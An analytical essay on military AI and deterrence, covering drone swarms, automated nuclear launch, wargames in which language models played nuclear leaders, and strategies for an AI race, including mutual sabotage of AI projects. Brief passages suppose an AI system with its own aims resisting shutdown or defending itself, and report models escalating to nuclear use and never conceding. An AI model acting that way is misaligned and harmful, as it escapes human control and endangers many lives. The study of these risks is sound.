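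He also gives reasons to doubt the gloomier predictions. Armed forces want weapons that work, leaders want to keep control, and faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. The danger is probably greatest while a technology is new and people trust it too much. In one set of experiments, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when their training contradicted it. Leaders' wish for control is a good reason to expect humans to keep control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker reason to expect the same for missile defences and drones, where waiting for a human can lose the battle.

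### Cheap forces in large numbers

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and his colleagues at RAND advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass and deception. Their case for mass rests on the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every aircraft in a battle can shoot at any enemy, a side's strength equals the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number, because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

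ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 superb jets fighting 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, so the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000. The drones' strength is 950² = 902,500, so they win with about 300 left. The RAND team takes the nine-to-one ratio from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51 in 1945, and thinks it is about the best any side can expect against a sophisticated enemy.

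Making up for lower quality with greater numbers used to be expensive. But the team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that price, the 900 robotic fighters needed to match 300 J-20s would cost the same as 191 J-20s.

The result depends heavily on how many drones can fight at once. If they can only engage one at a time, rather than all at once, their strength grows in proportion to their number instead of its square. Matching the jets would then take 2,700 drones, which would cost as much as 574 jets. Real battles fall somewhere between these two cases, and a cheap drone may lack the range to reach the fight.

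Recent wars support a modest version of the argument. In Ukraine, cheap drones have helped a smaller army slow a larger one. In early 2026, good defences stopped most of Iran's drones despite their numbers, but the war still drained American interceptor stocks. If an interceptor costs 20 times as much as a drone, a defender can run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones, even while stopping nearly every one.

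Large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons help whichever side can build them. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think they could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. But the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that rivals could produce autonomous weapons faster, and that American superiority could wear away during a long war. A defender with thousands of drones can make a quick victory very hard, which is what conventional deterrence requires. An attacker can also use them to overwhelm the defender's first line.

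This gives some support to strategists like Colby who want an advantage on the battlefield, but it also makes that advantage harder to keep. An autonomous aircraft requires no pilot training and can be stored for years like a missile. Outsiders therefore have less activity to observe, so a rival could build a large force before anyone noticed. In models of preventive war, shifts in power are dangerous when they are fast and hidden.

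### Hiding and finding

The RAND team also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. It imagines "fog of war machines", programs that would plan how to deceive an enemy with decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. RAND researchers had proposed the idea in War on the Rocks in 2019. They suggested that an army could also plant signs of forgery in its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy's software for detecting fakes would reject it.

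The better argument for this view is that even a superintelligent program can't analyse information it doesn't have. ScienceBlog reports another argument, that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This is weak support, because a program can often find a good enough answer to an NP-hard problem.

Evidence from Ukraine is mixed on whether armies can still hide. Small drones watch the front so closely that it is hard to move vehicles there unseen, but both armies have still achieved surprise. Better hiding would protect retaliatory missiles and so preserve mutual vulnerability. But it could also conceal an army preparing to invade, which would weaken conventional deterrence.

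### Losing machines instead of people

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved a strike in response and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have found it much harder to hold back. But Iran might have been more reluctant to fire at an aircraft with a crew.

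Models of war show the same mixed effect. Schram's model includes a cost of fighting, *k*, which falls if machines replace soldiers. In the earlier example with a prize worth 8 and some risk of nuclear accidents, the defender needed a 68 percent chance of winning to deter an attack, because it was reluctant to fight. If machines halve *k* for both sides, the defender needs only a 53 percent chance. Allies might find such a defender more credible.

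When states lose less by fighting, they also save less by avoiding war. In the examples based on Powell's work, two equal states each lost 10 units per period by fighting, and a shift in power to 60–40 never led to war if the rising side bargained gently. If autonomous weapons reduce each state's loss to 2, the shift exceeds what the two sides save through peace. A declining state that looks about nine periods ahead should then attack.

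It is unclear whether real governments or voters respond this way. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the fear that robots increase public support for war, but leaders may care about casualties more than survey respondents do. For now, losing uncrewed systems does not clearly favour deterrence by superiority or deterrence by mutual vulnerability.

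### How a conventional edge becomes a nuclear danger

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, launched 117 small, cheap drones from trucks it had hidden near Russian air bases. They damaged part of the world's largest nuclear force, hitting bombers that Russia uses for conventional attacks on Ukraine but that can also carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20.

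Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and it still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines. A country with a smaller arsenal might have wondered whether the attack was the start of an attempt to disarm it. The episode suggests that a large, varied force can absorb such an attack, but it gives little reason to expect the same restraint from North Korea or Pakistan.

Autonomous weapons could also hit nuclear forces by mistake. If a swarm could not tell China's conventional DF-26 launchers from the roughly one-third that have nuclear missions, about 20 of every 60 launchers it destroyed would be nuclear. A human commander might notice the mistake and stop after the first few, but machines that had lost contact with headquarters would continue.

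The same problem affects command systems. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that attacking satellites is especially risky when one network warns of both nuclear and conventional attacks. It also notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A nuclear power that found an intruder in a shared network could not easily tell which forces the intruder wanted to disable. The more completely a state wins the conventional fight, the more likely it is to damage these shared systems, which makes it hard to keep superiority on the battlefield while leaving mutual vulnerability intact.

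### Would automation make nuclear threats more believable?

A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine that retaliated automatically would remove some of the doubt, because no one would have a chance to reconsider. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system partly automated retaliation by passing authority to surviving officers, although Horowitz notes that experts disagree about whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system to deter a nuclear attack.

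In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry about a state that uses automation to protect a conquest. They tested this in *Out of the Loop* (2025) with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat of nuclear attack in which either Putin would decide whether to launch or a computer would launch automatically.

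In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the launch was automatic, compared with 11 percent when he kept control. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

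The third experiment surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions of the explicit threat:

| MPs' average answer | Vague threat | Putin decides | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross it (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat barely changed how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that backing down was easier to justify to voters. The 2026 article describes automated threats as more credible but does not mention that the MPs did not find them so.

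The MPs' answers also call for some caution. Under the formula for a contest in risk-taking, a government should accept a 39 percent risk of nuclear attack only if what it is defending is worth at least about 64 percent of what the attack would destroy. The MPs still leaned towards crossing the line, so they either valued NATO's promise to Estonia extremely highly or did not mean their percentages literally. The survey also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to prove both that the system was on and that it could not quietly switch it off.

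Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. A false alarm could start a war with no officer like Stanislav Petrov to question it, and an enemy or a third party might hack the system. They cite war games by other researchers in which, in one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of teams able to hack the other side's nuclear command chose to launch a nuclear attack. Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, also made the British public more supportive of military spending, so a state that used such threats to win Estonia might then face a better-armed NATO.

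No government appears close to trying it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 assessment of AI in nuclear command and found that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used it for the first two in the war with Iran. They also saw modest diplomatic progress, as China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear powers, all but North Korea and Israel, have now made some such commitment.

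### War games between language models

Language models could influence a nuclear decision without controlling any weapon, by shaping the advice leaders receive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

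| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only through simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. It used tactical weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 percent of the others. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats a claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. In Payne's results, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising an alert.

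Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal, because its opponents learned to predict its restraint. Payne thinks this challenges the idea that material power decides outcomes. Four games are very little evidence, but they illustrate that superiority theory depends on a leader willing to exploit the advantage.

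A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varying the country and wording and asking each question five times. Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of its answers, but none chose actual use more than 1.9 percent of the time. A model that used nuclear weapons on 1.9 percent of turns would do so at least once in about 26 percent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's. Repeated turns therefore explain part of the gap. The rest is probably because the two studies used different models and every game in Payne's contest ended with a winner.

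The models were also inconsistent. The five answers to each escalation question all matched only 43 percent of the time, so an official who asked once could mistake a chance answer for considered advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, has used such a simulation to argue for more nuclear weapons in Asia. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, gave GPT-5.1 material from a war game that 15 people had played about a conflict over Taiwan. The model then controlled both sides in 100 simulated wars for each of four situations:

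| Situation | US wins | China wins | Negotiated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forces, roughly | 21% | 32% | 24% |
| More US nuclear weapons in the region | 35% | 19% | 31% |
| US uses nuclear weapons first | About 25% | Not given | Not given |
| China strikes Guam first | Not given | Not given | 37% |

With more American weapons in the region, China used nuclear weapons first in about 10 percent of runs instead of 15 percent. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. When the United States struck first, the war became a general nuclear exchange in a reported 13.7 percent of runs, which can't be an exact share of 100 runs. Keay and Peters also say that with current forces the United States was roughly 50 percent less likely to win than China, but its 21 percent chance of winning is only about a third lower than China's 32 percent.

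The increase in American victories is probably too large to be chance, but it is only weak evidence about China. The researchers wrote their own theory of limited nuclear war into the model's instructions, and one program generated both sides' decisions. More runs would show more precisely how GPT-5.1 applies that theory, but they would not show whether Chinese leaders would behave as the theory predicts.

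Payne's games give a clearer reason not to treat models as substitutes for leaders. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them in more than 300 turns. Kennedy gave up missiles in Turkey to end the Cuban crisis, and Khrushchev withdrew his from Cuba. Unlike the models, both men could also have died in the war they were trying to avoid. The games are better evidence about how models behave, and they suggest that a staff using one should test how its advice changes when it faces a deadline or the question is reworded. That evidence dates quickly, since newer models have already replaced the ones in these studies.

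### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on binding rules. A group of government experts has the task of working out what an international agreement might contain. The United States has generally preferred voluntary commitments to a binding treaty.

Any limit on autonomy will be hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with the 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can yet establish how an AI system will behave, and a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous overnight.

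Rules about conduct may be easier to enforce, because other states can see where a drone goes. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters at sea. Rivals could use it to share information about deployed systems and to explain an accident before the other side treated it as an attack.

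## How states might handle a race for decisive AI

Rules of conduct work best for weapons that other states can see. A rival cannot easily watch an AI program improve inside a data centre, and it may fear that the program will let its owner dominate everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls such dominance a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a state can get what it wants in every kind of competition and can keep doing so indefinitely. A decisive edge is a lesser advantage, which might let a state disarm a rival now but be worth little in ten years.

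The fear is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task. Nobody has built it, but some American officials already describe a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

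### What lasting dominance would require

The claim that AI could give one state lasting dominance depends on three assumptions. AI must speed up its own development, rivals must be unable to catch up, and the leader must have time to turn better software into military power.

The best-known account of the first assumption is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, so that ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They call this an "intelligence recursion" only if AI does all the research itself.

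AI is already speeding up research that people direct. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

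METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of that speed-up to AI. Without AI's help, the pace would be only about 1.2 times what it was. The overall estimate falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, though METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. These findings are good evidence that a feedback loop has begun, but only weak evidence that it will lead to a tenfold speed-up.

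The second assumption is harder to defend because the leader's head start may be short. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) discusses an objection by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Companies also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the gap exactly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a large one if AI took over its own development. Suppose the leader automates its research first and its progress speeds up at once, while the rival continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point. The leader's advantage at that moment, in months of progress at the old pace, would be:

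| Rival's delay | Research twice as fast | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months of progress | 30 months of progress |
| 6 months | 12 months of progress | 60 months of progress |

If the rival then speeds up by the same factor, it remains three or six months behind in calendar time. If a weapon takes both sides two years to build, the leader would have it only three or six months before the rival. For the lead to last, the leader's research would have to keep accelerating, or the leader would need some other advantage, such as many more chips. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China's shortage of computing power could stop it from competing even if it had the same models. But the rival can also steal from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a decisive lead is likely, partly because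 AI companies protect their work poorly and armed forces are slow to adopt new technology.

Weapons take years to build, which would slow both the leader in AI and its rivals. Construction of the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even if an AI could design a better submarine in an afternoon, a shipyard would still have to build it. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the same submarine to argue that the United States might be unable to modify its nuclear forces as fast as an enemy's AI found weaknesses in them. The leader would benefit most from an attack that needs only software, because nothing would have to be manufactured.

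In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. His argument is consistent with most of the evidence on missile submarines, so lasting dominance over Russia or China looks unlikely in the next few years. But a government that might lose its independence could think even a small chance of such dominance was worth acting on.

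### From a race to a war

Rendall and his co-authors describe several ways in which an AI race could lead to war. The table adds what else would probably have to be true in each case:

| Route to war | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Automation leaves leaders too little time in a crisis | Rivals are already in a crisis, and machines control something that can escalate it |
| Both sides think they would win | They disagree about the military balance and cannot settle a serious dispute |
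| A state fears that AI has exposed its nuclear forces | It also thinks an attack is close and cannot hide more weapons in time |
| A state attacks a rival's AI project to prevent dominance | It thinks the project is near success, the attack would work and the retaliation would be bearable |
| The race makes a conflict over Taiwan more likely | China or the United States already considers force there a real option |
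| People and an AI system each fear the other will strike first | The system has its own aims and enough power to resist a shutdown |

Most of these routes need several conditions to hold at once, which makes them less likely than they sound. If a preventive attack requires four conditions and each has an even chance, the chance of all four is about 6 percent. That figure assumes the conditions are independent, but a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could bring about several of them together. A government already fighting that war would be less afraid of starting one by bombing a data centre.

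Experts disagree widely about the risk of preventive war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates and Zachary Burdette's team at RAND at the low end. Rendall and his colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a state would start such a war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary office computing. But they also point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba. A government might accept such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

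### Winning the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that if AI improves itself rapidly, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He thinks the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents, because the leader could destroy a rival's forces without heavy losses. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to gain this advantage first and deter rivals through overwhelming strength.

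Racing makes the most sense to someone who thinks superintelligence is coming whatever the United States does, because American restraint would then affect only who gets it. A comfortable lead might also let the winner slow down and test its systems before using them. If Kroenig is right that an edge is safe when held by a state that wants to preserve the existing order, Americans and their allies could welcome an American edge in AI.

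A rival can still act before the lead is secure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an American project in a desert compound, which satellites could see and missiles could hit. They doubt that China would wait quietly to accept American terms. Powell's model of preventive war also implies a risk of attack, since the expected shift in power would be large, fast and permanent. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, each would be reluctant to fight over the project. Racing may therefore work if China either does not believe the project will succeed or fears war more than American dominance. Both are possible, but a strategy that relied on either would be risky.

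Racing also increases the chance that nobody controls the result. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race would accept a greater than one-in-ten risk of losing control, because falling behind would seem just as bad. Both theories of deterrence leave out this danger because they are based on the assumption that a state controls its own weapons.

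People who think the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage seem to accept more danger to get it. In a RAND policy game, players' views on this question affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but harm stability with China (*Infinite Potential*). Belief in decisive AI could therefore create some of the danger even if decisive AI is impossible.

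### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals deter each other from racing by threatening to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD). They think it already roughly describes the current situation, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and to damage.

A state would escalate in steps, starting by spying on AI developers. It could then bribe an employee or use hackers to secretly sabotage a training run, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

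Developers could bury their data centres, but Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The data centres would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree to forgo such protection, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and gradually replace spying with inspections.

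For this to deter anyone, each side must be able to see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. METR's experience at Anthropic supports his argument. After eleven weeks inside the company, with its cooperation, METR still could not rule out either that the pace of progress had risen by only 30 percent or that it had tripled. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers.

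It is just as hard to tell when a project has gone too far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could not reach a firmer conclusion even with extensive private data, so foreign spies would struggle to do better, though they might steal what Anthropic redacted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

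The right level of security would also be hard to achieve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would need enough protection to keep their models from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer see and sabotage them. A company cannot easily build defenses that only the Chinese and American intelligence services can get through.

The second requirement is a threat that would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote the most detailed critique of the proposal, and Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state, because the state would lose much the same thing whether it stopped its project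 voluntarily or a rival destroyed it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this second objection matters. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that builds it, and trying to build it takes resources worth 10. Trying is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. If successful sabotage also does other damage worth 50, for instance by starting a limited war, that threshold falls to 60 percent. Sabotage alone is deterrence by denial, and it deters only if it is nearly certain to succeed. If success is less certain, the saboteur must add punishment, which brings back the risk of war.

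Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend time and money on protection, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They add that AI companies are currently easy to hack and that a rival could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. These are good answers to the claim that only nuclear weapons would work, and they show that sabotage could delay a project. Whether a delay is enough depends on what the rivals do with the extra time.

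Third, each side has to believe that the other would act at a particular point, but not before. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also object to the lack of a red line. Everyone would know if a nuclear bomb had hit a city, but AI research is automated gradually. A state could add chips and reduce human supervision so slowly that no single step seemed worth a war.

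Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a red line, and that deterrence can work even if the line is inexact. For example, it is unclear which cyberattacks would bring an American nuclear response, but no enemy has shut down the American power grid to find out. Abecassis worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. Their point about ambiguity is fair when the deterred state can stay away from the line, but it is less convincing for AI companies, whose ordinary business keeps bringing them closer to it.

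The RAND critics fear that both sides would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without their proposal. They suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing from the leader. They are right that the danger already exists, but their proposal also asks states to prepare more cyberattacks and leave their own projects exposed, which could make an early attack easier to order.

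Delaney assigns a probability to each of three steps in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, states can't ignore mutual sabotage or rely on it.

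### Why sabotage differs from a second strike

MAIM resembles nuclear mutual vulnerability in leaving both sides exposed on purpose, and in treating some kinds of protection as a threat. The timing is very different:

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | After an enemy has attacked | Before a rival has finished |
| What the state must know | Who attacked it | How close a hidden project is to success |
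| What happens if it waits | It can still retaliate | It may lose its chance to act |
| Main effect | Punishment | Denial |

A state with submarines at sea can ignore a doubtful warning of attack because it will still be able to retaliate later. A state that relies on sabotage cannot safely wait, because the rival's finished AI might defend itself or disable the saboteur's weapons. Mazarr points out that this rewards whichever side can finish its AI before the other attacks. He says MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was stable because it made a first strike useless.

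Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of this. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The example is not encouraging, because the first campaign did not resolve the dispute over the programme and Iran, unlike China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Another difficulty is that a state's threshold for striking first depends on how much it would lose by striking. Suppose a state would lose 80 if its rival completed a superintelligence, and assume that sabotage would prevent this. If the state would lose only 4 by launching a cyberattack, the attack makes sense whenever the chance of a dangerous breakthrough is above 5 percent. If it would lose 60 by launching a missile strike on a nuclear power, the chance has to be above 75 percent. So states would probably use mild sabotage too readily and hesitate to use severe sabotage until very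 late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better protection against hackers would make this worse by leaving missiles as the only threat.

Mutual sabotage is therefore closer to a standing threat of preventive attack than to mutual vulnerability. It might still delay a race for a few years, which is all Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will do until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

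### Riding out the transition

A third approach is to accept that a rival may get ahead and try to prevent a disaster if it does, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller call this the AGI Rideout strategy and draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

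Mazarr's more detailed version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States spread out and protect its data centres, strengthen its power grids and computer networks, and practise running essential services when parts of them have failed. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI projects, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and promise not to attack those projects. He wants to preserve the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

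Of the four approaches, this is the closest to Wohlstetter's idea of a force that can survive a first strike. A state that can withstand an attack has less reason to panic about a rival's progress. It also doesn't have to know exactly how advanced the rival's AI is, which helps a great deal because even METR finds progress hard to measure.

Resilience might help even a state that loses the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents and misuse will consume part of what countries gain from AI. Suppose the first country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 60 to such incidents, while a second country starts three years later, gains the same amount and loses only 20. The first nets 40 a year and the second 80, so the second catches up six years after the first began. This assumes that the first country does not use its three-year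 lead to hold the second back, but those who believe in a decisive advantage expect it to do so.

Mazarr's case depends on AI improving gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly gains a large advantage in everything. He expects scientific discoveries to need testing and new products to need factories. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed makes his case somewhat less reassuring, though steady progress at twice the speed is still far from a sudden leap.

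Hendrycks and Khoja object that a hidden, heavily protected race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation". This is a serious problem for the part of the strategy that involves protecting the data centres that train the most advanced models. Schelling judged nuclear weapons by whether they gave their owner a reason to strike first, and a similar test works here. Protecting these data centres also protects a possible bid for dominance, and a rival can't tell from outside whether one is under way. A state could reduce this problem by first strengthening everything else, such as hospitals, power stations and missile submarines, which helps it survive a rival's success without threatening anyone.

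### Promising restraint and proving it

The fourth approach is for the leading state to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call such destruction "trampling" and want the United States to show that it would not trample others even if it could. They present this as a way to protect the United States from a preventive attack, so their argument doesn't depend on whether its rivals deserve restraint.

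A rival might doubt American promises for two reasons. The first is that AI might increase American power so much that today's penalties for breaking a promise would no longer matter. If breaking a promise did 20 units of damage to the country's reputation but brought a gain of 100 units, an aggressive government could act friendly until it was strong enough to break it. The second is that having so much power might change what American leaders want. Both reasons make unusually severe what Fearon calls the commitment problem, which is that a state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future power.

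Patell and Guest think the problem becomes easier if the rival is uncertain, as any real government would be. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it and a 40 percent chance that it would then trample China. The combined risk is 10 percent, which in the earlier example is high enough to justify a cyberattack but far too low to justify a missile strike. If American restraint cut the 40 percent to 15 percent, the combined risk would fall below 4 percent and a cyberattack would no longer be worthwhile. But if China were sure that the United States was about to gain the advantage, the same restraint would leave a 15 percent risk, still enough to justify a cyberattack.

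Some of their measures rely on public promises, diplomacy and rules about who can use powerful AI inside the government. Others would change the AI itself. Delaney, for example, describes training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. The most convincing measures would be what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They admit that the more effective ones may depend on technology that does not exist yet.

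Promises about government policy might not reassure a rival that worries about companies. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. American companies have since accepted military AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a promise that covered only government laboratories would leave out most of what China fears.

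Verification could make promises more believable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest chips that report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, stop working without a regularly renewed licence, or connect only to approved chips. Inspectors could use tamper-evident cameras to check that chips stay where their owners say they are. An AI inspector might examine a project's code and report only whether it broke an agreed limit, without revealing secrets.

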